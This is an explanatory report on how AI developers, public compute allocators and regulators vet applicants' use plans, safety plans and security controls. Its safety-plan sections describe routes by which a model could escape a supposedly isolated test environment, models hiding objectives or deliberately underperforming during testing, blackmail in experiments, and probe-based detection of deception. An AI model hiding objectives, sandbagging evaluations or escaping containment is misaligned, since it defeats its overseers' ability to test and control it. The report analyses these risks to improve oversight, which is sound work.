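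By default, approval covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. An organisation that wants to do security work for customers first needs approval for internal use and then a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic aims to decide on these in about a week and distinguishes three arrangements:

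- In a managed service, the organisation's own staff run Claude and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing these applications in October but had begun to accept them by December, for Defense Access only.
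- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

For a managed service, the organisation explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. An organisation that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

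### What OpenAI counts as an approved use

OpenAI's August 2026 terms confined customers to defensive, authorised work. OpenAI described the aim of these "Approved Use Cases" as real-world security testing, vulnerability research and defensive readiness, and excluded uses that may cause harm, disruption or unauthorised access. Customers had to notify OpenAI immediately if they suspected their staff of using the programme for anything other than an approved use.

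"Defensive" here describes the purpose, not the technique. In November, OpenAI sorted its customers' permitted work into secure software development, defensive operations and "authorized offensive testing". It listed malware analysis under both of the last two, so its categories do not assign each activity to a single purpose.

Governments get a narrower permission. In April 2026 OpenAI promised to extend the programme to governments "at every level", and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists possible uses from national security to benefits delivery. The August terms for Government Trusted Access for Cyber required the work to support an approved government mission, a government environment, or protected infrastructure that a government had validated. OpenAI ruled out offensive operations, malware deployment and phishing, as well as commercial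 product development and general corporate security, although ordinary business customers typically use their access to protect their own networks. A defence contractor could use government access for the approved mission, but would presumably have needed separate approval to protect its own offices.

The government terms therefore define the beneficiary more precisely than the purpose. This makes them easier to check, because nobody can confirm an applicant's intentions, but an agency can confirm that a contractor works for it. The first question on OpenAI's current form is whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports one.

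OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to treat client work differently. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, so a testing firm's staff can probably use Daybreak on a client's network under their ordinary approval. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt, because it also describes Daybreak as for "approved internal use only" and sends firms with externally facing work to a separate partner programme. Anthropic would require a second approval for the same work on a client's network. Neither company lets the client use the firm's access.

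### Public compute: detailed questions about science, few about harm

Public allocators mainly have to divide scarce machines among researchers. They ask applicants for more detail about their plans than the AI companies do, but mostly to find out whether the work is good and whether it needs the machine.

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers. Its Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, describes the selection process in its guidance, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. One member of the delivery team gives each application a "light touch review", considering whether the project fits the programme and uses AI in a novel way, what it will produce and for whom, and how it supports government priorities. None of these criteria concerns safety or misuse. Staff sort the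 applications into three tiers and, when there is not enough compute for everyone, choose partly at random among those in the top two.

Applicants also complete a compliance form, which assessors do not score. In its November 2025 guidance, UKRI's assessment criteria included whether anyone had raised concerns about the information in this form. That criterion is not in the October 2026 list, though officials may still read the form.

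UKRI did assess responsible research in a larger competition, the *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, and one of the four criteria covered ethical issues and how the applicant would manage them. After UKRI had checked eligibility, applicants each reviewed up to five of one another's proposals. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each reviewer gives the whole proposal a single rating from one to five stars. A proposal that meets "most" of the criteria to an acceptable level can receive three stars, so a poor answer on ethics does not necessarily rule it out.

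The reviewers work only from the written application. UKRI tells them to avoid asking questions, to treat anything unclear as a weakness, and to "focus on the proposal, not the person". This advice is sensible for judging research fairly, but reviewers who follow it can't test whether the applicant means what the proposal says. UKRI also treats Gateway route applications as ineligible if they link to outside web resources. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages links to public registries because it can check them itself.

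Later checks on Isambard-AI fall largely to the University of Bristol, which operates it. Under the university's *Access Terms*, users may run only the project they were given access for, as they described it. The university relies on the accuracy of their answers in any due diligence assessment. It can request information about their data and software to verify compliance, and suspend access if they seem to be breaking the terms.

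US researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which the National Science Foundation coordinates. According to Michael and Middelkoop (2025), *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a full request runs to three pages and covers the scientific goal, compute estimate, support needs and team. At least two peer reviewers judge it on six criteria: fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need for the resources, the team's experience, and the resource estimate. None of these criteria concerns safety. The focus areas include research on AI security and trust, but an applicant can satisfy the criteria without discussing how anyone might misuse the project's results. For eligibility, projects must attest that their users are at US institutions located in the United States, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently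 Asked Questions*.

Reviewers can check the compute estimate more closely than any other part of a NAIRR plan. Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer's job to grading a maths problem, in which each step from past experiments to requested hours has to make sense. One of the requests they label "excellent" is for 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It gives the monthly cost as $1,335, but the correct figure is $1,375. Anyone can find that error with a calculator, but there is no similar check for a statement that the project will benefit medicine. An applicant with a harmful aim can also produce an accurate estimate.

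After the award, NAIRR researchers submit brief progress reports and a final report. Michael and Middelkoop add that the pilot publishes the lead researcher's name, the project's title and abstract, and the resources it received, and that projects must share their results openly. This lets colleagues notice if the work has little to do with the abstract, although sharing results openly could also spread dangerous ones.

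In the European Union, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) gives companies access to supercomputers through its AI Factories. For Playground, the smallest access mode, applicants submit a brief explanation of their proposal's relevance, and EuroHPC JU assesses eligibility and technical fit within two working days. EuroHPC JU names no separate safety assessment for this mode. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU hours with approval within four working days, and its *AI Factories Access Calls* describes a Large Scale mode for anything above that. These descriptions separate the modes by the size of the request and the applicant's experience, not by the danger of the work. EuroHPC JU's related *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) states a focus on "ethical" AI, but that focus doesn't give reviewers a test to apply.

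The small size of the awards partly justifies these light checks. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the largest award in the UK competition comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for frontier training. A Gateway award comes to less than 0.04% of that threshold. But the amount of compute is a poor guide to the risk of specialised biological models, and engineering biology is one of the UK competition's priority areas.

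### The argument from profession to purpose

Grantors cannot observe an applicant's intent, so they often rely on what they know about the applicant's profession.

1. The grantor can establish that the applicant belongs to a profession that needs the capability.
2. Most members of that profession use such capabilities lawfully.
3. The applicant's plan describes ordinary work for the profession.
4. People with a career or a business to lose are unlikely to depart from their plans.
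5. The grantor may therefore trust the applicant to follow the plan.

A grantor can fairly easily check that an applicant belongs to a profession, but a firm's accreditation is weak evidence about the employee who will use the account. The grantor can address this by limiting access to particular people. In its two upper tiers, Anthropic lets customers add only members of the team named in the application. This solves most of the problem, provided that the customer knows its own staff.

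The claim about lawful use is open to selection bias. Even if nearly all penetration testers are honest, those who apply for a less restricted model may not be typical, because the offer also attracts people who want to misuse it. Some may join the profession to get access. Having a year-old company and two certified testers takes time and money, which should deter most ordinary criminals because they have cheaper options. It is less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, which can easily afford both.

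A plausible plan is weaker evidence of honest intent than it seems, because a dishonest applicant can copy one. Suppose 1,000 professionals apply, ten of whom intend misuse, and reviewers accept the plans of 90% of the honest applicants and 80% of the dishonest ones. They would approve 891 honest applicants and eight dishonest ones. The dishonest share would fall only from 1% to about 0.9%, and 99 honest applicants would be refused. Nearly all of the grantor's confidence would still come from the applicants' profession. A detailed plan is harder to fake, since the grantor can check a named client or system. This is a reason to ask for details and check them, not to trust a plan because it sounds normal.

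Having a career to lose deters people only if they expect to be caught, and it does little to restrain an employee under pressure from a government or a blackmailer. But a firm that could lose its access and accreditation has a reason to supervise its staff, including those not worried about their own careers. The threat of loss is therefore a stronger deterrent for established firms than for people working alone, which is a reason to offer individuals less access, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do.

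On this argument, the grantor has reason to think that most approved applicants will behave, but whether that is enough depends on the damage the others could do. A 0.9% false acceptance rate might be tolerable for malware analysis, where the user gains a modest advantage, but not for attacks on power grids. Anthropic demands more evidence in its higher tiers, which is consistent with this reasoning.

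### Vague plans, changed plans and clients

Suppose an accredited testing firm writes only that it will use a model for "security research and client work". Everything in its application could be true, yet the grantor would have learned almost nothing about what the firm will do. The firm could not realistically list its clients, because it does not know who they will be next year and may have promised confidentiality to its current ones. The grantor could still ask what kinds of systems the firm tests, who authorises each test and what happens to the exploits afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI can both request more information before deciding. A reviewer in the UK competition could only have marked the proposal down, which would have penalised an honest applicant who wrote badly as much as an evasive one. A vague plan also makes it difficult to tell, after approval, whether the customer has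 departed from it.

An applicant's plans may also change after approval. Suppose a group wins time on Isambard-AI to study battery materials and four months later switches to predicting the toxicity of new chemicals. The University of Bristol's terms put the new work outside the approved project, even if the group is looking for antidotes, but the university needs some reason to check. Progress reports like those NAIRR requires could reveal the switch, although the researchers who made it would write the reports. By contrast, a company with Red Team Access could move from testing its payroll system to testing its payment network and stay within its tier. Approving a category of work spares honest customers repeated applications, but it also gives the grantor fewer chances to reconsider. A reasonable compromise would be to require new approval only when a change might have altered the original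 decision, such as when the work has a new beneficiary or moves into a hazardous subject.

Clients are the hardest case for the argument, because the professional using the model may be working for someone with a different purpose. A criminal could pose as a manager at a logistics company and hire a reputable firm to test the company's network. The firm's staff would follow their plan, run the model themselves, and send the criminal a report on how to break in. The criminal would get this report without ever using the model. Anthropic's ban on showing customers raw output would not help, since the criminal wanted the finished report.

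Anthropic defines a managed service as work on systems that the customer "owns or operates", so the firm would be working outside Anthropic's approval, probably without knowing it. To prevent this, someone has to contact the logistics company through an address that the supposed manager did not provide. Anthropic approves the service rather than each client, which leaves that check to the firm. The items Anthropic tells applicants to prepare do not include an explanation of how they check their clients.

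## Safety plans: checking the safeguards a developer claims

A use plan usually fails because the applicant lied or changed its mind. A safety plan can also fail when the applicant is sincere, because a developer may wrongly believe that a safeguard works. The grantor therefore has to ask four questions: does the plan exist, would it be adequate if followed, is the developer following it, and does it work?

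A developer seeking compute to train a more capable model might well claim in its safety plan that "our test environment is isolated from the internet". Before releasing a model, developers test it on dangerous tasks such as breaking into computers. They run these tests on a closed network so that the model can attack only the machines set up for it.

| Question | Evidence about the isolation claim | What could still be wrong |
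|---|---|---|
| Does the plan exist? | A dated design document with a network diagram and a named person in charge | Nobody built what the document describes |
| Would it be adequate? | A specialist's review of every connection across the boundary, given what the model can do | The designers left a connection off the diagram |
| Is the developer following it? | Firewall settings, change records and traffic logs from the days of the tests | The developer selected or altered the records |
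| Does it work? | A determined attempt to get out, by testers at least as skilled as the model | The testers missed a route |

The environment might have no direct connection to the internet but let models install software from an internal server that fetches new packages from outside. Even if staff follow the plan exactly, the environment is then only as isolated as that server. A reviewer who knows how package servers work would ask about the server, but one who checks only that the document is complete would probably approve the plan. A better design could also fail if an engineer opened a temporary connection to fix a fault and forgot to close it. This kind of isolation failed at OpenAI in July 2026, so a developer can claim in good faith that its environment is isolated and still be wrong.

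A grantor can check in a few minutes that a plan exists, but finding out whether it works takes time, expertise and the developer's cooperation. The evidence also goes out of date. If expert testers fail to escape the environment in March, their result is much weaker evidence that it is secure in September, when a more capable model is running inside it.

### What the EU and California require in writing

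Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which commits them to writing two kinds of document. A framework sets out in advance how the developer will identify and measure severe risks, which capability levels will trigger which safeguards, and who is responsible for what. A model report applies the framework to one model and gives the test results, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

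California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to safety incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The isolation claim would fit most naturally there. When the company releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets or security.

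European officials can check more than Californian ones. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand more information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. In the isolation example, it could ask for the network design and the firewall logs. But its power to evaluate covers the model and does not expressly extend to attacking the developer's test network to check its isolation.

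California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it gives no agency routine power to inspect or test. Officials therefore mostly have to compare a company's framework with later events. If a supposedly isolated environment turned out to be connected, the state would probably learn of it from an incident report or a whistleblower.

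California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. An outbound connection would clearly break a promise of "no outbound connections during cyber tests", but it is hard to say what would break a promise of "appropriate isolation measures".

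### How much the published frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and her colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI measured how specific these promises are. In December 2025 they graded the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

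Many of the criteria follow from the idea that a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and pairs it with a measurable standard for the safeguard. For the isolation claim, the pair might be that if the model can break into a well-defended company network, a team of experts must have spent two weeks trying and failing to get out of the test environment. A company that cannot meet the standard should stop development or deployment until it can. Without such a pair, an outsider who learns that the environment is isolated still cannot judge whether it is isolated enough.

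Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
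| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by making only promises that at least one competitor had already made. This matters because companies may object that standards from nuclear power are unrealistic for a young industry.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. For safeguards against losing control of a model, companies typically described research they hoped to do. Many avoided committing to major decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider". Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

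Some of the lowest scores concern whether anyone inside the company checks that staff follow the plan. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explanation when they revised their frameworks. A grantor that relies on a framework should therefore keep a dated copy and make the developer report any changes.

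These percentages don't measure how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do. A company with excellent safeguards and a short framework would score badly. The benchmark is also SaferAI's own. Siméon Campos, who works there, co-authored the study and was the lead author of the risk management framework behind the criteria. Another group could reasonably choose different weights. But the finding that matters most to a grantor, that "may consider" rules out almost nothing, depends little on the weights because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

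Six companies have since promised to strengthen their internal checks. Under a White House accord of 29 September 2026, they agreed to set controls during training and deployment, have internal teams verify that the controls work, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). They also committed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) points out that many of the same firms made a similar pledge in 2023, and that people discovered nearly all of 2026's cases of misbehaving AI agents only afterwards.

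### Whether tests of behaviour can verify a safety claim

So far the example has been a safeguard around the model. Developers also make claims about the model itself, for instance that it has no hidden objectives. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued that the usual tests cannot establish such claims, however well testers carry them out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

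1. AI rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, does not show early signs of escaping human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers and outside testers mostly gather this evidence from behaviour. They give the model tasks or try to provoke it into misbehaving (known as red-teaming), and record what it does.
3. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
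4. A clean record therefore cannot establish that the property is absent.
5. Evidence from inside the model could help, but independent testers rarely get the access they would need, and the methods are still immature.
6. The available evidence therefore cannot support the claims that the rules call for.

To support the first premise, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each, they compared the model access that the accepted forms of evidence seem to assume with the access that outside testers routinely get. They call the difference the "audit gap". They ranked access on five levels: observing the model's behaviour, reading documentation, seeing some of its internals, seeing all of them, and working inside a state body. They judged that special access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's rules on systemic risk, but that testers would need access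 that nobody yet provides at scale for SB 53.

This is probably the weakest premise. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, but does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company may satisfy the letter of a law through self-attestation, and say they are measuring whether anyone could verify the underlying claim. They also compare SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have required third parties to determine whether models were safe, but which the governor vetoed. They argue that the legislature kept the claims about catastrophic risk and dropped the means of verifying them. They wrongly include civil penalties among the things dropped, since SB 53 has some. But they are right that a reader could easily mistake a published safety framework for verified safety.

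The third premise is sound if the model can tell when it is being tested and can hide the property completely. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. But testing would still sometimes expose a model that hides imperfectly. Suppose a grantor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that thorough testing would expose such a model half the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 5%. If testing could never expose such a model, the chance stays at 10%. Clean results are therefore some evidence against a hidden objective, but their strength depends on how well the model can hide it, which the grantor doesn't know.

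Tests that examine a model's internals have produced promising results. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That error rate would still cause trouble in ordinary use, because if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe would probably catch it but would also flag about ten honest ones. In a separate exercise, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. Both results required access to internals that outside testers do not normally have.

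A developer may not need to prove anything about the model's objectives. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments for a model's safety: that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. Only the third depends directly on the model's objectives. A developer making the second argument can assume that the model is hostile and have testers do their best to get past the safeguards. For the isolation claim, this means attacking the network boundary to check that nothing inside can get out, whatever the model's objectives.

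Seth and Sankarapu partly allow for this reply, because they accept behavioural testing for narrow, well-defined properties. They also note that controls on how a model operates have substantially reduced blackmail in experiments, although the underlying tendency remained. The reply gets weaker as models improve, because testers can show that a barrier holds only against attackers no better than themselves. A model asked to attack the barrier might also hold back on purpose. Even so, a grantor can learn more by testing a barrier than by testing a model's intentions, so it should prefer plans that still work if the developer has misjudged those intentions.

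Seth and Sankarapu propose limiting the legal weight of behavioural evidence. They would also let testers who already have voluntary early access use linear probes, compare a model before and after training, and swap internal values between two runs to see which values change its answers. This seems worthwhile for the developers of the most powerful models, but a public allocator could not realistically ask for it when reviewing a small research project.

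### When the government tests the model itself

A government can run its own tests instead of relying on a developer's results. In the United States, developers may volunteer for this under the executive order of June 2026, which provides for up to 30 days of early access. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to lead development of a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.

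This addresses a weakness in safety plans, since a developer that tests its own model may choose easy tests or fail to bring out the model's full ability. The NSA also knows a great deal about hacking. But the order provides for tests of the model's cyber capabilities, not of the developer's safeguards. If officials found that a model can break into well-defended networks, it would be more important to know whether the developer's test environment is isolated, but the tests would not show whether it is. A model could also deliberately perform badly for government testers, which is the problem that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

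Covered status means only that the government considers the model capable enough to matter, not that it has certified the model as safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that participants may face probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results, so officials could also examine parts of the safety plan.

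Much of the process is secret. The tests are classified, and the order says only that the agencies should share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". According to Semafor, the White House does not plan to publish details of its assessment framework. It had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

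Semafor's columnist observes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, but doubts that the government has much to hide yet. He thinks the assessments mainly give officials early warning of new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, and the answers might help attackers. But officials could publish the procedure, including who makes each decision, which kinds of model they test and what happens afterwards, without revealing the tests.

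The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The objection is slightly too strong, since the order gives other agencies a part in developing the tests, but outsiders still can't check the result. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. For now, another grantor learns little from hearing that the US government has assessed a model, because it doesn't know what the model had to do or how it performed.

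### Security controls that recipients must attest to

Customers who use a restricted model on its developer's servers have less to explain about the model's safety, but they must protect their access to it. A criminal who steals an approved customer's login gets the same capabilities without applying. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in its Cyber Verification Program to attest to more controls at each higher tier.

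| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Required; must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 | Must resist phishing | Must resist phishing |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; no long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Company email accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Not required | Required | Required |
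| Single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection | Not required | Not required | Required |

Multi-factor authentication requires users to log in with something besides a password. It resists phishing if a fake website cannot capture and reuse that second factor, as with hardware security keys. An API key works like a password for software. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in files that other people can read, and replacing them every week limits how long a stolen key is useful. Anthropic recommends moving to a system in which a program proves its identity each time and receives a credential that soon expires.

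Anthropic can check some of these controls without relying on the customer's word. Customers manage their API access through its Console, which keeps a workspace inactive until its key settings meet the tier's requirements. The Console also counts users in the two upper tiers. If a customer exceeds its limit, the Console cuts off the program in every workspace until the number comes down. For those tiers, it also requires customers to turn off API keys, which is stricter than the weekly key replacement they attest to.

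Anthropic has no comparable view of a customer's background checks, office laptops or outbound network controls. The network controls are the customer's own version of the isolation claim, and a customer could wrongly believe it had blocked all unnecessary connections. Some in-house teams submit an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, which are outside assessments of an organisation's security. But Anthropic also accepts other proof of a security programme, such as a long-running bug bounty, and established testing firms can qualify with a professional credential instead. For managed services, an Anthropic help page from October 2026 asked applicants to confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off, which makes someone answerable for the statement but doesn't test whether it is true.

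OpenAI makes a similar distinction between individuals and organisations. It can check for itself whether individuals have turned on its Advanced Account Security setting, but organisations may instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. This is convenient for large companies that already run their own login systems, but OpenAI then has to trust those systems to control access.

Outside evaluators may need much deeper access than customers, because they examine models for safety problems. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), a RUSI task force proposed a way to match security controls to the level of access. The proposal drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

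Hurel and her co-authors use a matrix to rate each type of model access as high, medium or low for each type of risk. If an evaluator can only send prompts, the risk that they find ways around the model's safeguards is high, and the risk that they steal the model by copying it through its answers is medium. The risk of theft is high if the evaluator can read the weights. An evaluator who can change the weights could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor, and Hurel and her co-authors consider this the most dangerous type of access. They describe the ratings as indicative and want developers and evaluators to revise them as evidence accumulates.

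They then suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To guard against theft, a developer could keep the weights in an environment from which nobody can export them, screen the evaluator's staff, and require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards. It could also issue credentials that expire automatically, so that access doesn't linger. Some of these controls need no attestation because the developer runs them itself. For example, a developer that hosts the secure environment doesn't have to trust what the evaluator says about its own network.

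Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's "security posture" before it gets access. This goes further than asking for a signature, but they do not specify how secure an evaluator must be, and no shared international standard for such access existed when they wrote. A developer could therefore set requirements that only large firms could meet, and exclude the small independent evaluators most likely to find fault with its model. Requiring less of evaluators who only send prompts than of those who handle weights would reduce that danger. Publishing the requirements would also reduce it, because evaluators could then see whether a developer applied them consistently.

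## What a review of documents can and cannot detect

Grantors usually begin checking claims about ownership, planned use or safeguards by reading the documents the applicant has sent, and some stop there. From these documents alone, a reviewer can judge whether the file is complete, consistent and plausible, but a file that passes these checks may still be false.

### Complete, consistent, plausible and true

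Suppose a start-up asks a public allocator for 50,000 GPU hours to train a model that finds tumours in hospital scans. Its application is complete if the start-up has answered every question and attached every document. It is consistent if its parts agree. For example, the hours should match the number of chips and weeks requested, and the director who signs should be the one named in the incorporation papers. It is plausible if it fits what the reviewer knows about such projects. It is true only if the start-up has the scans and intends to train that model.

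A reviewer can't establish that last point by reading, because a dishonest start-up can send the same documents an honest one would. If the two files are identical, the reviewer has to accept both or refuse both, and experience won't help because there are no differences to notice.

Reading a file can still show that it is false. If the start-up requests 100 chips for 10 days and reports this as 50,000 chip-hours, the file is wrong, because the correct total is 24,000. But such a contradiction may be an honest mistake, and a careful liar will avoid it by checking the arithmetic.

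Third-party documents aren't independent evidence if they reach the grantor through the applicant. If a start-up submits a scanned letter in which a hospital agrees to share its medical images, the reviewer still has to confirm the letter with the hospital.

### How many dishonest applicants a review stops

Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for access and 20 of them intend to misuse it. Reviewers refuse 12 of the 20 (60%) because their files contain contradictions or evasive answers. They also refuse 49 of the other 980 (5%), because honest applicants make mistakes. If the 20 prepare their documents well, reviewers refuse only 4 of them (20%). These rates are illustrative, but they show how much detection depends on the applicants' skill in preparing documents.

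| Outcome | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 12 | 4 |
| False acceptances | 8 | 16 |
| False refusals | 49 | 49 |
| Total approved | 939 | 947 |
| Share of approved applicants who intend misuse | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Share of refused applicants who are honest | 80% | 92% |

Without any review, 2% of approved applicants would intend misuse. The review cuts that share by more than half when dishonest applicants are careless, but only slightly when they are careful. If reviewers caught 5% of the dishonest applicants, they would catch no more than if they refused one application in 20 at random.

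Overall accuracy is misleading here. At 60% detection, the reviewers decide 943 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a grantor that approved everybody would be right in 980. The review is worthwhile only if stopping one misuser matters more than wrongly refusing about four honest applicants, or about twelve at 20% detection.

The eight applicants who get through at 60% detection are also unlikely to be typical of the 20. They prepared best, and people who can plan a convincing application may be better at planning an attack.

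Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days. If everyone refused in the example reapplied once, and new reviewers read the files afresh with the same error rates, false refusals would fall from 49 to two or three, but false acceptances would rise from eight to about 13. A grantor can limit that rise by keeping the first file and asking applicants why their answers have changed.

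### Covert tests of radioactive-material licences

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested document review with fictitious companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses organisations to hold radioactive materials, though most states issue these licences themselves under agreements with the NRC. GAO wanted to know whether someone with no legitimate use for these materials could buy them, perhaps for a "dirty bomb", which uses conventional explosives to spread them.

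Three reports describe the tests: Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) and GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022).

| Report | What investigators tried | Result | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | One licence application to the NRC and one to a state; purchases using an altered licence | The NRC granted a licence; investigators withdrew the state application; two suppliers agreed to sell | Suspended licensing and issued new screening guidance |
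| 2016 | Three applications from companies with empty premises; purchases using the licence and an altered copy | One licence granted and two not; two suppliers agreed to sell | Trained officials and, in 2019, required visits to all unknown applicants |
| 2022 | Purchases using a forged licence | Two US suppliers shipped material; a foreign supplier exposed the forgery | Reminded licensees of the rules and planned a stricter one, which failed |

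In 2007 the investigators applied for a licence to own machines, typically used on construction sites, that contain sealed radioactive sources. Nine days after they posted the application, an NRC examiner telephoned to explain what was missing. Among other things, the examiner asked the company to certify that it would return the machines to its office before taking them to a new site. The company had no office and no sites. The investigators faxed the certification anyway, which made the application more complete but no more accurate, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they had applied.

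NRC guidance already listed 12 screening criteria, with suggested checks such as searching for the company online or asking a state agency whether it was registered. But examiners could skip these checks if they saw nothing suspicious, so a convincing file could lead them to skip the ones that would have exposed it. Kutz and colleagues argued that even a few searches or telephone calls would have raised serious doubts. They were probably right about the searches, but a call about registration might have reassured the examiner, since the investigators had incorporated the company.

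The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and sent it to two suppliers, who offered to sell them more material than the NRC had approved. One supplier's representative said his company looked at the front page and the permitted quantity but did not confirm either with the NRC. An AI company would take the same risk if it accepted an approval letter from another grantor without contacting that grantor.

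An independent panel later examined the NRC's process. According to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008), the panel concluded that the investigators succeeded because they had learned from public guidance what a credible application needed and what the agency would do with it. The panel recommended that the NRC consider removing details that could help malicious applicants.

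Secrecy hurts honest applicants, though, because they need the same guidance. Secrecy matters less when a check works even on people who expect it. For example, the state examiner who received the second application told the investigators that she would visit their office and storage facilities before granting a licence. The investigators withdrew the application because they had neither.

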